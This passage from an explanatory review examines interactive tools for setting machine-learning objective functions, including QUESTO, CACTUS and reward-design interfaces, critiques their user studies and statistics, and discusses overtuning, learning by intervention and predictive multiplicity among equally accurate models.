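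The charts can reveal problems that the rule behind the warning can't detect. While inspecting a different conflict, James notices that 74 counties marked as examples of "medium" death rates have other recorded labels. The rule compares two lists of IDs, so it can't detect this disagreement between one term and the data. James finds it because the warning prompted a close look at the rows. Prompting such inspection may be the most useful thing about CACTUS's warnings, and even some false alarms would do it.

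### Trade-offs among the available models

People who work on optimization usually use "conflict" in a different sense, to mean that improving one goal makes another worse, as happens along a Pareto front. The three forests in the earlier QUESTO example had Critical and test-accuracy scores of (1.0, 0.70), (0.9, 0.82) and (0.6, 0.90). All three are on the front, and the more accurate forests do worse on the marked clients.

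CACTUS would report no conflict here, because test accuracy has no list of marked rows to compare with Critical. The officer's request is not contradictory either, since it is sensible to want both high accuracy and correct answers for profitable clients.

The trade-off describes only the models that the search has found so far. If another round produced a forest with (1.0, 0.90), all three of the old forests would drop off the front and the conflict would disappear, with no change to the officer's goals or data. But further searching will not find a model that gives the two identical borrowers different answers.

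Das and Endert suggest a way to detect conflicts of this kind, though they left it out of CACTUS. A program could go through the records of many rounds and look for terms that repeatedly fail together. This would help a user decide when to stop. But if none of 200 candidate models satisfies both terms, it may be that no model can, or that the search tried too narrow a range of settings. The officer would need to widen the search before concluding that the goals are incompatible.

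### Opposed updates during training

Researchers who train neural networks on several losses at once have a third notion of conflict. For each loss, the training program can calculate the small change to the network's parameters that would reduce that loss fastest. (The gradient is the opposite direction, in which the loss rises fastest.) If two losses call for changes u₁ and u₂, the usual measure of their agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

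cos = (u₁ · u₂) / (|u₁| |u₂|)

The cosine is 1 when the changes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) calls a negative cosine a conflict and defines the conflict rate as the share of recorded training steps with a conflict.

A training step can improve both goals even when the cosine between their changes is negative. For example, in a network with two parameters, gradient descent might change them by (2, 1) to reduce loss 1 and by (−1, 1) to reduce loss 2. The cosine between these changes is about −0.32, but their sum is (1, 2), and a small step in that direction reduces both losses. If the user triples the weight on loss 1, the cosine stays the same, but the sum becomes (5, 4), and a small step in that direction makes loss 2 slightly worse.

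The definition in *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracks this more closely. It counts a conflict only when a loss's own gradient opposes the combined gradient, so it would count the tripled weight as a conflict but not the equal weights. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) also concludes that agreement with the combined gradient is the key to balancing tasks. In its image experiments, well-chosen loss weights kept the combined update from working against an edge-detection task.

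Conflicts of this kind can't arise between the officer's goals in QUESTO, because Critical and test accuracy never update the forest. In a neural network, a conflict describes the model at one moment of training, on one batch of data. In *TRINITY* (2026), a study of finding highlights in videos, the cosines between three losses were negative early in training and then settled near zero. Adding a method designed to reduce conflict made the early values fluctuate less, but they still settled near zero.

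The frequency of such conflicts seems to depend on what a researcher counts as separate tasks. Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on text in six languages and found that the cosine between languages seldom fell below −0.1. For a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text, the cosines were mostly positive. They conclude that conflicts are rare in training large language models, although common in computer vision.

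Their tasks, however, all applied the same goal, predicting text, to different data. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that the cosine can show how two goals are related only if the program computes both gradients on the same examples. The researchers tested this on a chemistry data set in which every molecule had labels for every task. When they split the molecules so that the tasks shared fewer of them, the cosines became a steadily worse guide to how the tasks were related. Li and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that different kinds of text are compatible in training, but weak evidence about different goals for the same text. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the mathematics rewards, which did set two goals for the same answers, correctness fell early in training while the model learned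 to be brief.

Some reported conflicts are milder than they sound. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives a "negative ratio" of 53.8% between the gradients for writing a report and for meeting clinical constraints, and treats this as confirmation that the tasks conflict. But two unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time. If the ratio is the share of negative cosines, 53.8% is only slightly above chance, and the size of the cosines matters more than how often they are negative.

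It is also unclear how much harm opposed gradients do. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) notes that many researchers consider them a main reason training on several tasks can hurt performance, but others disagree. In *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), networks trained to classify two items in the same picture did better than networks trained on only one, even though the two tasks conflicted weakly.

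In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a network got worse at predicting hardness when it also learned to predict electrical resistivity. The average cosine between the two tasks was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The paper calls this a slight conflict, but a value this close to zero is hard to distinguish from no relationship at all. The amount of data seems a more likely cause. The network explained 87% of the variation in hardness when trained with 5,000 resistivity samples, but 76% with 25,000, about 31 times the number of hardness samples. A warning based on negative cosines would probably have switched on and off more or less at random while the hardness predictions got worse.

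## What studies of these tools measured

Judging by how they work, QUESTO's sliders and CACTUS's warnings can teach a user something about the objective function but very little about the chosen model. Each tool's designers ran a small user study. Both studies measured how quickly people worked, how well their models scored and what they thought of the tool, but not whether they understood the model they ended up with.

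### QUESTO against code and automatic search

Das and colleagues recruited 16 students who could write basic Python and knew a little about machine learning. Each student built classifiers, both with QUESTO and by writing code, to predict the departments of San Francisco city employees from 5,000 records of their pay and benefits. The first of three timed tasks called for a Similarity goal, the second for Critical and Candidate, and the third for seven goals at once. For comparison, the researchers also ran an automatic model search that optimized only a standard measure of accuracy.

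The students specified their goals faster with QUESTO than by writing code, and three of them ran out of time on the third task when writing code. The researchers had supplied the rows to mark, so this result shows that clicking on rows is quicker than writing code about them. It doesn't show that people choose better goals with QUESTO. The students also preferred QUESTO, rating it 4.69 for fun and 4.38 for intuitiveness on five-point scales, against 2.88 and 2.87 for writing code. They rated the two about equally flexible.

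QUESTO's models were about as accurate as the ones the students coded, but slightly less accurate than those from the automatic search. They did better on a "constraint satisfaction score", which Das and colleagues defined as:

satisfaction = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wᵤtᵤ) / U

This score is QUESTO's own objective function, O, divided by the number of goals, U. The weights already sum to 1, so a model that met all seven goals of the third task perfectly would score only 1/7, or about 0.14. A bigger problem is that QUESTO searched for models with a high O, while the automatic search never received the goals. QUESTO's higher score therefore mostly confirms that its search works as intended.

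### Checking the statistics

Das and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks the conditions for each person and checks whether one condition wins more often than chance would allow. With two conditions, n people and no ties, the test statistic is simple:

χ² = (wins − losses)² / n

With 16 people, each reported value implies a particular split. The table adds the p-value, the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two conditions were equal. Das and colleagues report p < 0.03 for every row.

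| Comparison | Task | χ² | Implied split | Actual p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, QUESTO against code | 1 and 2 | 16.0 | 16 to 0 | below 0.001 |
| Time, QUESTO against code | 3 | 4.0 | 12 to 4 | 0.046 |
| Model accuracy | 1 | 12.25 | 15 to 1 | below 0.001 |
| Model accuracy | 3 | 4.0 | 12 to 4 | 0.046 |
| Constraint satisfaction, QUESTO against automatic search | 1 | 6.25 | 13 to 3 | 0.012 |
| Constraint satisfaction, QUESTO against automatic search | 2 | 2.25 | 11 to 5 | 0.13 |
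| Constraint satisfaction, QUESTO against automatic search | 3 | 9.0 | 14 to 2 | 0.003 |

A χ² value must exceed about 4.7 here to give p < 0.03. The two values of 4.0 are too low for that, though just high enough for the more usual threshold of 0.05, and 2.25 is too low for either. For ease of use, Das and colleagues report a χ² of 48.03, which is impossible because the maximum is 16 for 16 people, or 48 if the researchers pooled all three tasks.

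The speed advantage on the first two tasks is well supported, since all 16 students were faster with QUESTO. The weak result for constraint satisfaction came from the task that used only the Critical and Candidate constraints. QUESTO scores both on training rows, which deep forests mostly predict correctly anyway, so the automatic search may have satisfied these constraints fairly well without being given them.

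### What the students could not work out

Das and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that QUESTO's workflow "does not help users understand the underlying modeling process". Students often wondered which of their actions in the previous round had raised or lowered the score. One wanted to see how much each goal had contributed to a change in the model's output. Another, P13, was unsure what was happening in the background without seeing the weights as numbers.

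A student's score in QUESTO can change between rounds because the student changes a goal or a weight, because the search builds a new pool of forests, or because QUESTO switches to new test rows. To separate the effect of their own change from the other two, a student would need to repeat a round with the same goals and weights and see how far the score moved. Few people would do that with a seven-minute limit.

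A student could still make progress without knowing the cause. P15 found it hard to improve a classifier with more than four goals, but said that QUESTO let them quickly test different weights and rankings until they found a good classifier.

### CACTUS and beating the machine

Das and Endert tested CACTUS with 14 master's and doctoral students. The study had no comparison condition because they knew of no similar tool, and they say it could not establish the statistical significance of any result. They could still have asked some participants to look for conflicts in a notebook without CACTUS.

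Participants first worked with objective functions that the researchers had written. Thirteen of the 14 found the right conflicts. All 14 then took the correct steps to resolve conflicts, although CACTUS failed to record the changes for two participants, perhaps because of a bug or a slow connection. Resolving the conflicts between one pair of terms took about three minutes on average. Das and Endert call this quick compared with writing code, but they didn't time anyone writing code.

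These results show that people can read the conflict display and use its controls. They can't show that people resolved the conflicts sensibly, because the goals weren't their own. A participant who finds a loan application that someone else marked both Critical and Ignore can remove the overlap, but has no basis for deciding which mark was the mistake, as a loan officer would have to.

In the last task, participants had eight minutes to improve a classifier that predicted cancer death rates in US counties with a validation accuracy of 78.24%. They averaged 10.23 rounds, or about 47 seconds per round including training, which left little time to look at which counties a model got wrong. Eight participants both changed weights and resolved conflicts, four only resolved conflicts, and two only changed weights. Eleven exported an objective function from an earlier round.

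Das and Endert report that 88.34% of their 14 participants improved on the baseline, but that figure is impossible, since 12 of 14 is 85.71% and 13 of 14 is 92.86%. They also report an average of 10.23 rounds, which is impossible for 14 people. Thirteen people completing 133 rounds in total would give that average, so one person's records may be missing.

Some participants treated the task as a game. P03 described "trying to beat the machine", which meant finding a better model than the one CACTUS's recommended weights produced. Das and Endert see this as a strength because it made people explore more and enjoy it, and they suggest adding features to encourage such play. But a player only has to notice which of two accuracy figures is higher. The recommended weights are also random in the early rounds, which makes them a weak baseline.

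Other participants wanted to know more. P02 sometimes couldn't tell how to change the weights or which of two terms should keep the conflicting rows. P01 found the tool easy to operate but hard to use well, and said, "It would help to know how the function was driving the modeling process".

Das and Endert conclude that seeing conflicts and a score for each term helps people interpret how well a model meets their expectations, but they leave open whether an objective function can explain a model. Their conclusion depends on ratings and comments, because no task required people to do more with a model's score than compare it with another score.

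### What each measure can show

The measures in the two studies provide different kinds of evidence about a higher score, understanding of the objective and understanding of the model.

| Measure | Higher score | Understanding of the objective | Understanding of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to specify goals (QUESTO) | None | Weak: people can enter goals without knowing exactly what each term rewards | None |
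| Model accuracy (QUESTO) | Direct | None | None |
| Constraint satisfaction (QUESTO) | Direct, on QUESTO's own formula | None | None |
| Finding conflicts (CACTUS) | None | Some: people can see which rows two terms share | None |
| Resolving conflicts (CACTUS) | None | Weak: people can remove an overlap | None |
| Rounds completed and baseline beaten (CACTUS) | Direct, but only on validation data | Weak: trial and error would be enough | None |
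| Ratings (both) | What people believe | What people believe | What people believe |
| Comments (both) | None | Some: P13 wanted to see the weights as numbers | Some, mostly of its absence: people didn't know why the score had changed |

Neither study asked participants to predict a model's output on new cases. The column for understanding the model is nearly empty because the researchers didn't test that understanding. Some participants may still have learned a lot about their models from QUESTO's confusion matrices or CACTUS's charts.

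### How tuning can raise a score without improving the model

Beating a baseline is weaker evidence of a better model when the user tried several models and kept the one with the highest test score. Suppose a loan officer tries ten forests, each of which would be right on 82% of all future applicants. With 123 test rows, chance typically moves each score by about 3.5 points. If chance affected each score independently, the best of the ten would score about 87% on average. The officer would seem to have gained five points by keeping that forest, but it would still be right on only 82% of new applicants. In practice, forests tested on the same rows share many of their mistakes, so the false gain would usually be smaller.

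The same reasoning applies to the final CACTUS task. If a participant's ten new models were no better than the baseline and all 11 scores differed only by chance, each model would be equally likely to have the highest score. At least one new model would then beat the baseline 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time, which is slightly more than the 88.34% that Das and Endert report. Many participants may well have found better models, especially if the baseline was easy to beat, but we can't tell from the share who succeeded.

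An inflated score does little harm if the model is still the best one available. It is more serious when a lucky score leads a user to replace a better model with a worse one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning and measures it as the difference in error on new data between the current choice and the best of the choices so far. If the officer switches from a forest with a validation accuracy of 0.82 and a true accuracy of 0.84 to one with a validation accuracy of 0.85 and a true accuracy of 0.81, the true error rate rises by 0.03 even though the displayed score improves.

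Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in the records of seven large studies of automatic tuning. Among runs in which tuning had found a real improvement at some point, about 60% had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with settings that did worse on new data than the first ones tried. In one study that they examined more closely, having 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. Ten rounds with QUESTO, which may feel like a short search to the user, cover 1,000 models at 100 forests per round.

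QUESTO partly protects against this by using fresh test rows in each round. If a forest does well in round one because the test rows happen to suit it, the same settings have to do well on different rows in round two. But all 100 forests in a round still compete on the same rows. The final validation set then gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen forest, unless the user returns to tuning after a disappointing result and checks again on the same rows.

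Research on automatic tuning partly supports this design. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) reports that drawing a new split of the data for every group of settings often led to a better final model. The benefit was largest when the search relied on a single held-out set, as QUESTO does within each round. Schneider and colleagues found that this reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely overall, but lowered the odds by about 23% when the search used a single held-out set and a measure of how well the model ranks cases.

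CACTUS displays the validation accuracy of every model in its gallery, which makes it easy to keep choosing the highest-scoring one. In Das and Endert's worked example, an analyst named James sets aside 100 counties as a test set, but the example doesn't include the final model's results on them.

### Newer tools

Some later tools let people see much more of the model's behaviour. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that trains a simulated human arm to reach for targets and press buttons. A designer could use it to estimate how tiring a public touchscreen would be. The reward function has four terms: the distance to the targets, a bonus for reaching each one, a bonus for finishing the whole task, and a penalty for muscular effort. Users set the weights, which are part of the training objective, and the equation on the screen changes to match. Pop-up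 notes give the smallest and largest value each term can take, which makes the weights easier to judge. Users can also watch videos of the trained arm.

Bhattarai and colleagues tested MyoInteract with 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, eight of them new to reinforcement learning. Each spent up to 15 minutes setting up a task, waited 20 to 60 minutes for training, and then studied the plots and videos for about five minutes. They rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, averaging 3.58 that it was easy to set up a task and 3.75 that it was easy to assess the trained policy. Several said the videos were the most intuitive way to judge the policy.

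The questionnaire didn't ask participants to predict what the arm would do. The closest question was whether the policy had met their expectations and, if not, what they would change next. Several participants proposed different reward weights, for example to make the movement less jittery. Training the arm again with those weights would have tested whether they understood the reward function's effects, but the workshop included only one round of training. One participant asked to preview how changing the parameters would affect the learning, which suggests that the equation alone didn't make this clear.

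A second round might not have taught them much anyway. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports that the behaviour of simulated arms was "quite robust to weight changes". In one task without an effort penalty, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% accuracy, although training took longer with larger weights. But too large an effort penalty could make the arm fail. A user who tried a few moderate settings could easily conclude that the effort weight hardly matters, and not expect the arm to fail at higher ones.

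Other tools learn the reward function from people's choices. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people watched clips of a simulated one-legged robot and chose the behaviour they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these preferences and supplied the rewards for training. The new display maps all the clips and lets users compare whole groups, instead of showing two clips at a time as the usual method does.

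Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning gave preferences using a group display and using pairs, for 21 minutes each. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group display, and 10.8% of those were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The resulting policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with the group display and 648 with pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance with so few people. Participants rated the group display as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use.

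The error rate comes closer to a test of understanding than anything in the QUESTO or CACTUS studies. The researchers had told participants that the robot should move to the right and that the higher robot was better in a near tie, so a wrong answer meant someone had misapplied a known goal. But the error rate only measures whether people can apply the objective, and the researchers didn't ask participants what the trained robot would do. The display also hides the network's predicted rewards to avoid influencing people's choices, but this prevents users from checking what the network has learned from those choices.

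Two further studies also focus on getting the reward right. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners adjusted reward weights for a spacecraft-landing game. Six of them also saw a score for how well the reward function agreed with an expert's preferences. The first research question was whether this score helped them choose weights that improved training. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does measure understanding, by having people rate how well they understood the purpose of a robot's questions, but not how well they could foresee its behaviour.

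### The case for judging them as specification tools

The designers of these tools could reply that they built them to help people state goals, not to explain models. This is a good defence of QUESTO. Das and colleagues asked whether it was easier and faster to use than code, how accurate its models were, and whether the models met users' goals. Their study addresses all these questions, even if some of the statistics are wrong. A lender could use QUESTO to choose a forest and a separate method such as LIME to explain the forest's decisions.

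The defence is weaker for CACTUS. One of Das and Endert's three research questions was whether the tool helps users compare objective functions and understand the trade-offs between them. Their evidence was mainly how many rounds people completed and how many people returned to an earlier version. A participant could complete rounds and return to earlier versions by watching the accuracy figure and ignoring the trade-offs.

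Specifying goals also requires some understanding of what the terms reward. An officer who takes the name Similarity literally will ask for the wrong thing, even if they work quickly. Neither study tested whether participants could explain what a term rewards or say which of two models a given set of weights would favour. Either test would have helped show whether people had asked for what they wanted.

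Das and Endert could easily have added a basic test of whether participants understood the model, as researchers have done with other systems that people can adjust. After the eight minutes of tuning, they could have asked each participant to predict the final model's output for ten unfamiliar counties, then compared the answers with those of people who had seen only the finished model and its score.

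## Whether changing a system and watching the result teaches people how it works

People who have spent time adjusting a model might well predict its answers better than people who see only the finished model, because changing a weight and watching what happens is a small experiment, and experiments are usually a good way to learn about causes. This is the best argument that an interactive objective function could explain a model. Researchers have tested versions of this idea, mostly by letting people change something other than the objective.

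### From a change to a rule

To learn by experiment, a user changes one thing, sees the effect, forms a rule and applies the rule to a new case. Suppose the loan officer picks an applicant whom the forest refuses. The application contains seven facts, most with only two possible values, so there are only ten ways to change a single fact. The officer changes the credit history from bad to good, and the answer switches to "approve". When the officer changes it back, the forest refuses again, because a trained forest always gives the same answer to the same application. The officer guesses that the forest approves people with good credit histories, and checks the guess on another applicant.

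The guess could still be wrong, because the effect of changing one fact in a forest can depend on all the others. In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the facts, the same change to a fact always moves the total by the same amount.

A weight slider makes every step harder. In the earlier example, the officer raised the weight on Critical from 0.5 to 0.8, and QUESTO replaced forest C with forest A, an entirely different model.

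Chance then obscures the effect, because QUESTO uses new forests and new test rows in every round. Chance moves each score by about 3.5 points, so the officer would need about 25 rounds at each of two slider settings to be reasonably sure that a 2-point difference was real. Participants in the CACTUS study averaged about ten rounds in total.

It is also hard to tell what people's changes do when they steer a network during training. Geissler and colleagues paused training after 25, 30, 35 and 40 passes through the data and had participants rearrange a map of how the network grouped its data. Participants saw the updated performance after each stretch of training. But by then the network had also done five more passes of ordinary learning, so its score could have risen even if the participants' changes had no effect.

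Lastly, the effect the officer sees is mostly a score. Of 123 test rows, forest C gets about 101 right and forest A about 86. With these same scores, they could disagree about as few as 15 applicants or as many as 59, depending on how many mistakes they share. After several rounds, the officer may correctly conclude that more weight on Critical tends to raise the Critical score, but this rule about the objective doesn't help predict the answer for a new applicant.

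### Changing the inputs

The clearest evidence that people learn from intervening comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 199 people examined a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort university applicants into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half the versions also included a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

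Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of several changes would most help an applicant or which decision a new applicant would get. Most people would guess that better grades help, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes and asked what raising each one would do.

| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding out of 7 | Minutes spent |
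|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Changeable applicants | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Changeable applicants and bar chart | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 |

Being able to change the inputs raised scores by about two correct answers, roughly twice the gain from the bar chart. It also took people almost five minutes longer, so some of the gain may come from extra study. Cheng and colleagues describe this as time spent using the interface "to answer quiz questions", which suggests that the interface was still available during the quiz. If so, some participants could have found answers by entering the applicant's details and reading the decision.

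A linear model is also the easiest kind to learn this way. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment could also make up their own applications, but the model was a random forest, and they could not reliably predict its output. Every participant had this option, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

Experiments that test people's decisions are less encouraging. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Most groups could also consult five kinds of explanation through a dashboard or a chat, and one kind let them change the application and see the AI's new answer. People with explanations agreed with the AI in 85% to 89% of their final decisions, compared with 74% for people who got only the advice, but they were not significantly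 more accurate.

The danger is clearest when the AI was wrong and the participant had started out right. In those cases, people without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for people with the dashboard and 11% for people with a chat run by a language model. According to the paper's abstract, the chat interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the paper's statistical tests don't support this. People who used the language-model chat did worse than the other explanation groups on the one objective measure, which compared the facts they considered most important with the facts that had the most influence on the AI.

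Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested interactive explanations with 1,296 people in each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and in the third they guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some participants could change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see whether the AI's prediction changed. They made no better decisions than people with fixed explanations and accepted the AI's mistakes about as often. In the tasks about defendants, though, they were more likely to call the AI's help useful.

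Some of these participants experimented with the AI during training and then made their predictions without it. This is close to a proper test of learning, because any benefit had to come from what they remembered. In the tasks about defendants, they did no better than people who had never seen the AI. But they had only six training examples and little to learn from the AI. In one of these tasks, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for unaided people, and it had no advantage on defendants younger than those in its training data.

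Liu, Lai and Tan also watched 15 people use an early version. Participants either used the controls only when prompted or played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," and a loan officer given a row of sliders could easily have the same problem.

People may also need to see more than a few isolated changes. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. Only those that gave a range of values, rather than a single value, significantly improved understanding over no explanation. Participants read the explanations and didn't make the changes themselves, but someone who tries altered applications one at a time also sees single values, and may need many of them to work out the range.

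Newer tools make what-if questions easier to ask. In *SimXAI* (2026), people asked a chat assistant what a model would predict if, for example, a glucose reading were 50. Over 30 sessions, a better language component raised the share of questions about the model that people answered correctly to 84.1%. But they could consult the assistant, so this shows that they could get the right answer from it, which is easier than predicting the model's output without it.

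### Changing the model

EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders, lets people change the model itself. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested it on messages about hockey and baseball. Its classifier multiplies a few numbers together:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × r₁ × r₂ × …

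The first number compares how many messages are in each folder. Each r is how many times more likely a word is to appear in a hockey message than in a baseball message. If a user drags the bar for "ice" until its ratio rises from 3 to 6, the odds of hockey roughly double for every message that contains the word once. EluciDebug immediately highlights the messages whose predicted topic has changed, so the user sees how one adjustment affects individual cases. An undo button reverses the change.

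Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version with no explanations or bars, in which they could only label messages. Everyone then looked at 12 short messages on two new topics and wrote down which topic the classifier would choose for each and why. A researcher graded the reasons but not the predictions.

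Users of the full program scored 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the others. Most of the difference came from words that had no obvious link to a topic but happened to appear in the training messages. On these, the scores were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. But users of the full program could see a chart of the classifier's words during the test, so they could have read some answers from it.

Neither group learned much about folder size. The full program's users averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it, and most people in both groups got none of them right, even though the program showed folder sizes in every explanation. Folder size had no bar to drag, so perhaps people learn mainly about the parts they can adjust directly. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because the same group got both the explanations and the bars.

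Users of the full program understood the classifier better, but they did not always build the more accurate one. With a small set of words, their classifiers had an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the other group. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the other group had the higher average, 0.94 against 0.87. That group had given their classifiers more to learn from, labelling an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47.

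People can change a model's training data and still miss the basic idea of how the model works. *TofuML* (2025) describes a device that lets novices train a sound classifier with their own recordings. Some participants recorded the same sound source for different categories, although the classifier could distinguish the categories only by sound.

A 36-person study by Zöller and colleagues comes closer to the loan officer's situation. It examined a system that searches for models automatically and explains its work. According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better.

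### Control and confidence

Control can make people more willing to use a model whether or not they understand it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Before starting, some participants chose whether to use a model's predictions. When they would have to accept the predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, but not change the model itself, 73.9% chose it.

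Charts of how the model used each factor made little difference to whether people chose the model; 63.9% chose it with the charts and 60.2% without them. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that detecting one reliably would take about 1,300 people.

Their experiment repeated the main finding of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) that people preferred an adjustable algorithm even when they could adjust it very little. In both studies, people with this control also made better predictions, largely because more of them used a model that predicted better than they did. Neither study tested what people knew about the model. Users of QUESTO or CACTUS could likewise become comfortable with a model because they helped choose it.

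People's sense of how well they understand a model is also unreliable, as the falling ratings in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment showed. Cheng and colleagues' control group rated its understanding at 4.70 out of 7 after seeing only a list of attributes, then got 39% of the questions right. People who could change the inputs gave higher ratings and knew more, so their extra confidence had some basis. But the bar chart improved people's answers without significantly raising their ratings. In the study by He and colleagues, participants abandoned correct answers. The researchers suspect that an illusion of explanatory depth caused this, although they didn't test it directly.

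Seeing more of a model can also raise confidence without changing what people do. In the first apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which participants changed nothing, people who saw a simple model's two multipliers were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw an eight-feature black box, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people.

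### What carries over to objective functions

None of these experiments had people change an objective and then predict the new model's answers. The successes came from systems that let people make one change, get a repeatable result and see it on individual cases, so these findings carry over best to objective functions that let people do the same.

The slider in Han and colleagues' fairness network blends two fixed sets of parameters, so a user could watch one applicant's score while moving the slider, then move it back and get the original score again. Each movement changes many parameters at once, but the change in score isn't due to chance.

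QUESTO could come closer to teaching the officer how the model works by keeping the same forests and test rows while the officer experiments, and by listing the applicants whose answers change. When forest A replaced forest C, the officer would see between 15 and 59 applicants instead of two scores. Having the officer guess the changes first might also help. In a third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 participants estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the multipliers corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

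Even with these changes, the officer could learn a rule that holds for the two forests but not for the objective. Suppose the list shows that forest A refuses more single applicants than forest C. The officer might conclude that giving more weight to profitable clients makes the model refuse more single people. But QUESTO chose A only for its Critical score and accuracy, and the next search could produce a forest with the same two scores that refuses fewer of them.

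## Why models with the same score can behave differently

A formula for the score may help explain what a forest does, even though two forests with the same scores can treat single applicants differently, because people can often predict behaviour from a goal when they couldn't predict it any other way. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, quote an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that the car will end up at the airport even though you can't predict any of the turns.

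Michaud and colleagues suggest that the same holds for trained agents, because a goal may be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They expect this difference in complexity to grow, since agents' methods will become more complicated as their abilities improve, while human goals will stay about as complicated. If so, the objective function could become the most useful explanation of a very capable model. They still recommend studying policies directly to catch failures caused by imperfect training.

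The prediction about the airport assumes that your friend is a competent driver, is heading for the airport rather than somewhere else on the same road, and is driving in fairly normal conditions. The prediction is also easier because only one place counts as success. A loan model's goal is much less specific, because a model can be right about 90% of applicants in an enormous number of ways.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

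Suppose two classifiers each classify 900 of the same 1,000 loan applications correctly. The only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", so the classifiers disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. Each makes 100 mistakes, so they disagree on 200 applications if none of their mistakes overlap, and on none if they make the same mistakes.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a general version of this limit:

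share of conflicting predictions ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + ε

Here ε is the largest amount by which the other model's error rate may exceed the best model's. The less accurate the best model is, the more the two models can disagree.

They also give an example with 100 cases in four equal groups, defined by two yes-or-no facts. The right answer is "yes" only when exactly one fact is true. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the facts with a cutoff, can get at most three of the groups right. There are four ways to do this, each with 75% accuracy and each wrong about a different group. Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 cases, and all 100 cases get a "yes" from at least one and a "no" from another.

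Marx and colleagues use two measures to describe such disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a lender switched to another model that is about as good. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one such model. In a set of American criminal records, replacing the best linear model with one that was 1% less accurate could change more than 17% of the predictions about who would reoffend. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

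The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers now call a group of models with nearly equal scores a Rashomon set. Breiman worried mainly that equally good models can lead to different conclusions about which facts matter. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that people who are refused a loan may reasonably question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved it.

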